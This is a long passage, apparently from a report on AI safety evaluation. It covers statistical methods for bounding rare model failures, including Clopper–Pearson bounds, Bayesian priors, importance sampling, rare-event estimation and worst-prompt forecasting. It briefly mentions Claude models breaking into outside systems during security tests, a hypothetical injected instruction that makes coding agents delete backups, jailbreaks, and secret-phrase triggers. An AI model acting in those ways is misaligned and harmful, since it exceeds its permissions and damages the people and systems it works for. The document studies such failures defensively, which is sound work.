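Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. That seems right for comparing models on a benchmark. There is more reason to accept the extra width when making a safety claim, because Clopper–Pearson guarantees its stated confidence at every failure rate, while the alternatives achieve theirs only on average. When a sample has no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is about $2.7/n$, but a model with exactly that failure rate would produce such a sample 6.7%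 of the time instead of 5%.

### Ten thousand clean reviews of the invented system

In an exposure-weighted sample, the average chance that a review turns out to be a failure equals total risk divided by total exposure. The evaluator can therefore pool all 10,000 reviews, compute one upper bound on the failure rate and multiply it by the invented system's 568 million units of exposure. (The reviews in different slices have different failure rates, but this only makes the two bounds below slightly cautious.)

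If all 10,000 reviews are clean, the upper bound on total risk is 568 million × 3.00 / 10,000, or about 170,000 units. If the reviews contain three failures, the estimate is about 170,000 units and the upper bound is 568 million × 7.75 / 10,000, or about 440,000. So an evaluator with a clean sample cannot rule out as much harm as three failures would lead them to estimate. The normal approximation would give a one-sided bound of zero for a clean sample and about 332,000 units for three failures, which is a quarter too low.

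A total of 170,000 units is only 0.03% of the exposure, but the bound doesn't show where the harm might be. It could be 170,000 failures in general chat, 8,500 in health and emotional advice, 850 among coding agents, or 17 on dangerous requests. The last case is possible because a sample of 1,761 of the month's 10,000 dangerous requests would miss all 17 about 4% of the time.

Sampling by volume gives a much worse result. It includes only one clean review of a dangerous request, so the upper bound on the failure rate $p$ comes from $1 - p = 0.05$. The model could therefore be failing on 95% of dangerous requests, causing 95 million units of harm. The table gives the bound for each slice, based only on that slice's clean reviews.

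| Slice (invented example) | Clean reviews, by volume | Harm could be up to | Clean reviews, by exposure | Harm could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 9,000 | 30,000 | 1,584 | 170,000 |
| Health and emotional advice | 900 | 598,000 | 3,169 | 170,000 |
| Coding agents with tool access | 99 | 5.9 million | 3,486 | 170,000 |
| Requests touching dangerous biology or cyberattack | 1 | 95 million | 1,761 | 170,000 |

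(Each bound has 95% confidence taken alone, so adding a column up would not give a 95% bound on the total.)

A developer with the volume-based sample could still truthfully say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.03% of interactions are failures. In a month of 100 million interactions, that allows almost 30,000 failures. The system receives only 10,000 dangerous requests in that month, so the claim could be true even if the model failed on all of them.

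### Claims beyond the reach of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, when manufacturers were starting to hand critical aircraft systems over to software. Regulators expected catastrophic failures of those systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test for this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 units at once would cut the average wait for one failure to 114 years, and one failure is still too little data for a good estimate.

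The two NASA researchers also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

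The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently, two would fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable. A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of its safety filter also assumes that the two fail independently.

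Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a long run without failures. Suppose that the observer starts with a *uniform prior*, in which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the next $m$ are also clean is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

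If $m$ equals $n$, this probability is barely more than one half. The paper does the calculation for hours of operation and gets exactly one half. Ten thousand clean reviews therefore give about an even chance that the next 10,000 will be clean too. If those reviews are a simple random sample, the chance that a further 100 million interactions will all be clean is about one in 10,000.

A uniform prior is an odd description of anybody's beliefs, because it makes a failure rate between 50% and 60% as likely as one below 10%. Littlewood and Strigini therefore also considered an observer with reasons to trust the system. They asked what this observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer must already put that chance at 46% before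 testing, so the 1,000 hours add only four percentage points.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), compares self-driving cars with the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to see about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

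Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles would be enough to support a claim about either. A test without failures can therefore be large enough to support claims about frequent, milder harms while providing almost no evidence about the worst one.

#### When running the test is cheap

Unlike an aircraft, an AI model is quick and cheap to run. Three billion responses is little more than a day of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. Butler and Finelli allowed for systems like this, which can be tested much faster than they are used. In their example, a system receives one input a month but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each, so testers could check it against the aviation standard in 16 days.

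Someone still has to judge the outputs. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible since their original paper, and that doubts about the test equipment and the judge then become more important. If the judge wrongly flagged even 0.1% of 3 billion acceptable responses, people would have about 3 million flags to check. At two minutes each, that would take one person about 50 years of full-time work.

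Industries have responded to these limits in different ways. The civil aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quoted in 1993 sets no numerical target for software errors and relies on good development practice instead. They objected that good practice doesn't show that the software is as reliable as required. The British nuclear industry didn't allow safety cases to assume that software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

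Bishop and colleagues describe a requirement at that level for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A review of the plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler backup system built in hardware. Testing after the reactor received its licence supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

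Other writers have cited the 1993 paper as proof that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading in their later article because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do.

### Starting from a belief

Bayesian methods let people combine what they already believe about a system with the results of a test. The calculation requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. An expert may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that this system cannot fail in this way", but not the rest of the prior. When a test finds no failures, the invented parts of the prior can determine the answer.

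*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the beliefs that the expert can defend. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the worst result. Bishop and colleagues, who published an early version, point out that this is harsh without test data. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of the probability belongs to a system that always fails, so the expected failure rate is about 1%.

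Clean reviews improve this dramatically. Let $\theta$ be the expert's prior belief that failure is impossible, and suppose that if failure is possible, it happens at a rate $q$. After $n$ clean reviews, the expected failure rate is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^n}$$

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a slightly more general version of this formula. The worst case is the value of $q$ that gives the formula its largest value. If $q$ were high, the reviews would almost certainly have exposed it, and if $q$ were tiny, it would hardly matter, so the worst value lies in between, close to $1/n$.

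With $\theta$ at 90% and 10,000 clean reviews, the worst $q$ is about 1 in 9,600. At that $q$, the reviews reduce the probability that the model can fail from 10% to 3.8%. Multiplying 3.8% by 1 in 9,600 gives an expected failure rate of about 3.9 in a million. The next table repeats the calculation for other beliefs.

| Prior belief that failure is impossible | Worst-case expected failures per million after 10,000 clean reviews | After 100,000 clean reviews |
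|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 11 |
| 50% | 28 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| 99% | 0.37 | 0.037 |

After 10,000 reviews without a failure, a uniform prior gives 100 in a million, so the 90% belief makes the result about 25 times better. Raising that belief from 90% to 99% has roughly the same effect as doing ten times as many reviews but takes no work, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it.

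The prior matters even more over a whole month of traffic. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, calculated the worst-case chance that a system will keep working without failure. With a 90% prior and a future period as long as the test, that chance is about 97%. It falls towards the expert's original 90% as the future period gets longer. For 100 million interactions after a test of 10,000, it is almost exactly 90%, so the clean reviews add practically nothing. They rule out a model that fails often, but almost all the confidence that the model has no rare failures comes from the prior.

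A prior can also make a test shorter. In their study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues assumed a 90% belief that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers. The cars would then need 69 million miles without a death to support a claim for which RAND calculated 275 million. With a 10% belief, they would need 476 million. For an AI model, a 90% belief that failure is impossible would reduce the number of clean reviews needed to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 7,500.

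This advantage disappears quickly once failures occur. A single failure leaves an expert who was 90% sure that failure was impossible with no useful bound. Zhao and colleagues' milder prior still gives a useful bound after a failure, but with 43 deaths on record, it required 79 billion miles for a claim that needed about 5 billion by RAND's method.

Choosing cautious assumptions is also difficult. Strigini and Povyakalo note that if an assessor tries to be pessimistic by assuming that a faulty system always fails, a single test without a failure would prove the system perfect. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst prior for a more general case, in which the test may include failures and the expert can state beliefs about several ranges of failure rates. They stress that the worst prior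 for one claim is not the worst for another, so an assessor has to repeat the search for each claim. They also report that even small departures from independence between trials can greatly change the results.

### What could justify the belief for an AI model?

The belief that failure is literally impossible is probably false for most language models, because their answers vary at random and even a very unlikely answer may be possible. However, Strigini and Povyakalo show that the method also works with a failure rate close to zero. If the expert is 90% sure that failures are rarer than one in a billion, the worst-case expected rate is still about 3.9 in a million. That belief needs evidence other than clean reviews, because no feasible number of them could support it.

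A developer might point to its record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all of $n$ projects. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the method's reliability, the expected chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% takes eight successes, and the developer would have to know that each of those eight models was free of the failure in question. Strigini and Povyakalo make the same objection for ordinary software, where years of use without trouble suggest, but never prove, that a product has no faults. The new model would also have to resemble the old ones, which is doubtful when developers change the training methods and models become more capable.

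The developer could make the narrower claim that the new model is at least as safe as the last one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, note that such arguments come up in licensing many critical systems. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing a new version of a car needs when the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

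Simple safeguards outside the model are a more promising basis. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could have a separate subsystem, built without machine learning, that does little more than bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a simple subsystem by conventional methods. The equivalent for a coding agent might be a permission system that prevents it from ever getting the password to a live database. An engineer could reasonably be 90% sure that such a barrier works whatever the agent tries, and 10,000 clean reviews would then add useful evidence.

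Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems that failed after thorough and costly safety assessments. In a later talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) said that the expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident rates are often wrong. If so, the share of past assessments that turned out to be wrong would be a better basis for the prior than the assessor's own confidence.

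A barrier of this sort also works only where a simple rule can separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Software can check whether an agent has a password, but judging whether an answer about a virus would help someone make a weapon requires understanding the answer, which takes a person or another AI model. In the invented system, a strong prior would therefore be easier to defend for some failures of coding agents than for dangerous requests, where 10,000 reviews that found no failures are still consistent with 17 failures a month.

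## Can failures too rare to appear in a sample be estimated?

A review records only whether one answer to one prompt was a failure. An evaluator with access to the model can learn more by asking the same question thousands of times or by computing how likely the model was to give a particular answer. Several methods use this information to estimate the rate of failures that would probably never appear in a sample.

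### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because hardly anyone sends the input that causes it, or because the model seldom gives the bad answer to an ordinary input. The failure rate in a slice combines the two:

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\, r(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of interactions with input $x$, and $r(x)$ is the chance that the model fails on that input.

Two hypothetical models both fail once in a million interactions on average. Model A always fails on one prompt in a million and never on any other. Model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it answers a prompt. An evaluator who collects one answer to each of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure from either model. With 1,000 answers to each prompt, Model B would produce about ten failures. Model A would probably still produce none, because there is a 99% chance that the 10,000 prompts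 don't include one that triggers the failure.

Most benchmarks collect one answer to each of at most a few thousand prompts, so they tend to miss rare outputs. A prompt with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harmful answer will almost always pass, yet a user who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* makes the same point about jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), one of which is likely to work given enough attempts.

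Angell and colleagues, whose result for Llama-3.1-8B was mentioned at the start, sent the same 313 harmful requests to five small models without using a jailbreak.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each, randomness off | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
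| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second.

With so many answers per request, even a very accurate AI judge could produce results like these by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. But only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer from Olmo, so if the judge's error rate was the same for every request, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. Unless Llama's answers were much harder to judge, most of the 74.0% is probably real.

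### Importance sampling

Ten thousand answers per request are expensive to generate and still too few to measure a rate of one in a million. *Importance sampling* needs far fewer. The evaluator alters a copy of the model so that it fails much more often, draws answers from that copy, and then corrects for the alteration. The correction works like the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives less weight to interactions that the evaluator deliberately over-sampled.

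For each answer that the judge calls a failure, the evaluator computes the probability that the original model would have written exactly that text, and divides it by the probability that the altered model would have. This *likelihood ratio* is the answer's weight. The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of answers drawn:

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} h(y_i)\, \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}$$

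Here $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the answers drawn from the altered model, $h(y_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities under the original and altered models.

In an invented example, a model has only three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer (invented example) | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 30% | 0.000267 |
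| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 |

A hundred answers from the altered model would include about 30 of answer A and 20 of answer B. The estimate is (30 × 0.000267 + 20 × 0.0001) / 100, or 0.0001, which is the original model's true failure rate of one in 10,000. The typical error is about 12%. The evaluator would need about 750,000 answers from the original model to get the same precision.

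#### When the weights go wrong

The altered model must be able to produce every failure that the original can. If it never gave answer B, the estimate would settle at 0.00008, which is 20% too low, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

The estimate can also be wrong if the altered model can give answer B but hardly ever does. If it gives B once in 100,000 answers, B has a weight of 2. About 99.9% of samples of 100 answers would contain no B answers and give an estimate around 20% too low. The remaining 0.1% would give an estimate about 200 times too high. The method is still right on average, but almost every estimate is too low.

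Angell and colleagues make their altered models by shifting the original's internal activity towards unsafe answers, without retraining it. A stronger shift produces more failures but also makes the weights more uneven. They therefore blend some of the original model back in, which also ensures that no answer becomes impossible. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

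Their estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from 10,000 ordinary answers. They could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of containing a failure at that rate. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates, because the researchers' comparison with ordinary sampling left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no failure. For Olmo-3-7B, only about 56 of the 313 requests remained. One estimate for Phi-4 is five in a trillion, a rate at which ordinary sampling would need about 200 billion answers to expect a single failure. An estimate that small might be correct, or it might be too low because the altered model misses some of the ways the original fails.

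Importance sampling does not correct the judge's errors. It estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including false alarms. In the invented example, a refusal has a weight of 2, so one wrongly flagged refusal among 100 answers would raise the estimate from 0.0001 to about 0.02. The evaluator can have a person check the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

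#### One wording is not one request

A failure that is rare for one wording of a request can be common for another. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% under the worst rewording.

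Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, so the researchers also took 100 of the requests and drew 100 ordinary answers for each. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings. An evaluator should therefore estimate $r(x)$ for many real prompts and average the results, because even a precise estimate for one prompt reveals little about the slice.

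If an evaluator of the invented four-slice system did this for the 1,761 dangerous requests in the exposure-weighted sample and found an average failure chance of one in 100,000, the month's 10,000 dangerous requests would produce 0.1 failures on average, or 1,000 units of harm. That is far below the upper bound of 170,000 units from clean reviews alone. But the smaller figure holds only if the sampled requests are like the month's other dangerous requests, and drawing more answers for each sampled request doesn't remove that condition.

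#### Who can use it

The evaluator needs the model's weights to make this kind of altered version, and needs both models' probabilities for every answer. Developers have these for their own models, but outsiders usually don't. Angell and colleagues tested only small open models that answered a single message without writing out their reasoning first.

In principle the method extends to agents, but the evaluator would have to multiply the likelihood ratios from every turn in a run, so the weights would quickly become uneven. After 30 turns, a run with a ratio of 0.8 at every turn and one with a ratio of 1.25 would have weights more than 600,000 times apart. An altered agent with real tools could also do real damage. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) warns that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

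### Reaching rare outputs in other ways

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model and concentrates on the half-written answers that seem most likely to end in failure. In an invented example, the model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few words, two of them seem to be heading towards a failure. The method replaces these two with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. It cuts the other 98 down to 50, which share the remaining weight of 0.98, and the model continues all 100. If five of the copies weighted 0.0004 end in failure and no other answer does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

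The estimate is right on average even if the method is bad at spotting beginnings likely to lead to a failure, but choosing the wrong beginnings wastes effort. On one toxic-story task with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the best versions were roughly twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that relied only on the judge's score for the unfinished text was less than half as efficient.

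Liu and colleagues also report that their method had smaller errors than Angell and colleagues' method on three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over five runs of 1,024 answers, their estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But these failures were fairly common, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. Five ordinary samples of the same size would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%, so neither method improved much on ordinary sampling.

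Their approach has a clearer advantage when someone later widens the definition of failure, and developers revise their rules often enough for this to matter. An altered model built to produce the old kind of failure may rarely produce the new kind. When the researchers lowered the threshold for a toxic story and reused the old samples, estimates from the two methods based on altered models were about 60% too low, while those from most versions of their own method stayed within a few per cent.

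In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of itself in varying proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. For instance, if three successive blends complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, they would expect the next to comply 0.01% of the time.

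In the researchers' test, Qwen 3 4B had refused each request 100 times in a row, and the task was to identify which requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. Sorting requests this way is easier than estimating each request's compliance rate accurately. The method's estimates are also not guaranteed to be right on average, because they depend on a straight-line trend that the researchers observed in one pair of models and say may not hold elsewhere.

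### Estimating rare inputs

Sampling more answers to the same prompts can't reveal a failure that depends on a prompt nobody has tried. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this problem in a deliberately simple setting. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a model output one particular *token* (a word or piece of a word). The models had one, two or four layers and ran without randomness, so each input had only one possible output. The inputs were strings of tokens, each drawn at random according to a known rule.

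The researchers chose tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they knew from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

Researchers have tried two approaches. The first, importance sampling applied to inputs, searches for inputs that make the model produce a target token and weights them by how likely they were to arise by chance. The second, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find such an input. Its best version records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 records would give 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method then counts how many of these would lead to the target token, assuming that the two parts vary independently.

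Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because search is sometimes hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the hash's probability can be estimated by treating the output as random.

#### A fairer test

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies a problem in how Wu and Hilton's 2024 study compared the methods. That study's scoring formula gave an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, and the search methods often returned zero because they had found nothing. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by using the true rates to fit a correction to each method's estimates, but an evaluator looking for an unknown failure doesn't have those rates.

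The new scoring rule gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, so it can compare the raw estimates. It also has a setting for how much more it penalises underestimates than overestimates. With raw estimates, activation extrapolation became the strongest of the older methods.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a chance of one in 100 million, for example, can be split into eight steps that each have a chance of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the model's internal states that are closest to producing the target token, copies them and varies the copies slightly.

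The best method depended on how the score penalized errors. When it penalized underestimates and overestimates equally, the new method scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation method scored better because it tended to overestimate. A safety evaluator might prefer overestimates, but a method that overestimates by an unknown amount doesn't give an upper bound with a stated confidence.

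These tests differ greatly from deployment, where prompts aren't strings of independently chosen tokens and the failures that matter are seldom a single token. The new method can also reach internal states that no actual text would produce. Even the "true" rates are uncertain at the bottom of the range, since a rate of one in a billion corresponds to only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs. The paper presents its estimates as diagnostic evidence that can't certify a model as safe.

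### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues start from prompts that resemble those in deployment and ask how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They need a measure of how close each prompt came to causing a failure, even if it didn't cause one. They call this the prompt's *elicitation probability*, written $r(x)$ above.

They measured it in three ways. The method that needs the least computation is to calculate the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. They also calculated the probability of the key word in that sentence, assuming that an attacker had supplied the words before it. The most realistic method is to draw many answers and count how many contain the key word, but this takes far more computation.

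The forecast uses only the ten prompts with the highest values. The researchers convert each elicitation probability $r$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln r)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions the share of prompts above a high score $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

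They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. They then calculate the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability.

The next table shows such a line with invented numbers. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, $-\ln r$ shrinks by a quarter.

| One prompt in (invented example) | $-\ln r$ | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
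| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

In the main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

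The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Forecasts based on repeated answers were much closer in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which a later prompt succeeded more than half the time although no evaluation prompt had.

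The experiments covered deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set. That range would include the dangerous slice of the invented system, where 1,761 sampled requests would have to represent 1.2 million over ten years, a factor of about 680. General chat is outside that range, because 1,584 sampled interactions would have to represent 90 million in a single month, a factor of about 57,000.

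Total risk depends on the sum of $r(x)$ over all prompts, so a forecast for the worst prompt is not enough to estimate it. Many prompts with a tiny chance of failure can add up to more than the worst one. Jones and colleagues separately forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would match the harmful sentence. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

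#### When the line breaks

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the measured prompts and that the evaluation set contains the kinds of prompt that will turn out worst. Schwarzer and Niekum analysed what happens when either assumption fails. The forecast is too low if the line bends so that scores rise faster than expected, and too high if they rise more slowly. Even when the line is straight, the usual way of plotting the ten points tends to make forecasts slightly too high, which may partly explain why only 34% of the earlier forecasts were too low.

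A kind of prompt that is missing from the evaluation set is more dangerous. Suppose that in the invented table, one prompt in 50,000 contained an unusual instruction that made the model fail half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts would have a 98% chance of containing none of them. The line could then fit the ten highest scores very well, but it would still predict a worst case of about 2% for 100,000 prompts, when the true worst case would probably be 50%.

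Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates in practice too. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, 250 evaluation prompts gave a forecast for 2,050 other prompts that was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). The deployment set was only about eight times as large as the evaluation set, so forecasts can be inaccurate even well within the factor of 1,000.

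Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast works. During training they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small part and a large part, forecast the worst cases in the large part from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They allow only changes that lower a prompt's risk score, which discourages the model from becoming predictably bad. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The method seems less promising for failures that nobody anticipated, because the training prompts have to include the rare kind whose risk it is meant to make predictable.

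### What remains for deliberate search

Each method reaches a different kind of rare failure.

| Method | Failures it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling on outputs, and its alternatives | Unlikely answers to prompts the evaluator already has | Prompts of a kind the evaluator doesn't have |
| Importance sampling on inputs | Rare inputs, if the evaluator knows how likely each input is | Triggers that the search can't find |
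| Activation extrapolation | Rare inputs that no search finds, so far only in tiny models | Behaviour that ordinary internal activity gives no hint of |
| Forecasting from the worst prompts | Worse prompts of the kinds already in the evaluation set | New kinds of prompt, and bends in the line |

None of these methods is reliable for unusual kinds of real prompts that are missing from the evaluator's data. A deployment of billions of interactions will include many such prompts. As OpenAI has pointed out, even a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. Testers have to look for these failures deliberately, by inventing strange situations or having another AI model search for prompts that cause them.

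Wu and Hilton note that any search method can be used for estimation if the evaluator can calculate how likely each discovered input was to occur. Nobody can calculate that for a real user's message, but an evaluator can often count similar messages in the logs. Suppose testers of the invented system find a kind of instruction that makes coding agents delete backups in 2% of the runs that contain it. A search of the month's 990,000 runs finds 300 with such an instruction. The expected number of failures is 300 × 0.02, or six, which adds 1,200 units of harm to the estimate of total risk.

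This figure can become outdated overnight if someone publishes the instruction and attackers start using it. Failures with hidden triggers are even harder to estimate. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase, the phrase may appear in no log and be as hard to find as the input behind a cryptographic hash. The upper bound from a clean sample would still be valid for the month the sample came from, but it could not be relied on for a month when somebody uses the phrase.

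## How should coverage of total risk be reported?

Suppose nobody qualified is available to judge the invented system's dangerous requests, so the evaluator uses all 10,000 reviews on the other three slices. A report could truthfully give the coverage as 0.01%, 75% or 82.4%, because people use "coverage" for several different shares.

| Meaning of "coverage" | Figure in the invented example |
|---|---|
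| Share of traffic sampled | 0.01% of interactions, from slices that hold 99.99% of them |
| Share of slices touched | 75% (three of four) |
| Share of exposure weight in sampled slices | 82.4% |
| Share of possible failure types known | At most about 71%, on counts given below |

The share of traffic scanned is a poor measure of the share of risk covered. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI search that chose those transcripts had overlooked a set containing a fourth. Anthropic then widened the scan to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The first scan covered only 0.03% as many transcripts as the last, but it found three of the four incidents.

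The share of slices touched depends on how the boundaries are drawn. Splitting general chat into seven topics would raise the invented figure from three in four to nine in ten with no extra reviews. A slice can also count as touched when it gets very little testing. Qi and colleagues rated seven benchmarks on eight dimensions of agent behaviour and deployment. AgentDojo, a test of agents' resistance to malicious instructions, touched six of them, but only two were core targets.

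Exposure weight is the most useful of the four for total risk, although any uncertainty about the severities carries over to it. These shares all describe where the evaluator looked, not the probability that the system is safe. A model that failed in all 10,000 reviews would have the same 82.4% coverage as one that never failed. Hüger, whose protocol reports driving results together with the slices that lack evidence, writes that "coverage alone does not measure perception quality."

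### What a missing slice can hide

If all 10,000 reviews of the three sampled slices are clean, the upper bound on their harm is 468 million × 3 / 10,000, or about 140,000 units. For the dangerous slice, the sample doesn't rule out failure on every request, so that slice could add as much as 100 million units, about 700 times as much. Doubling the reviews of the three sampled slices would cut the 140,000 to 70,000 but wouldn't change the 100 million.

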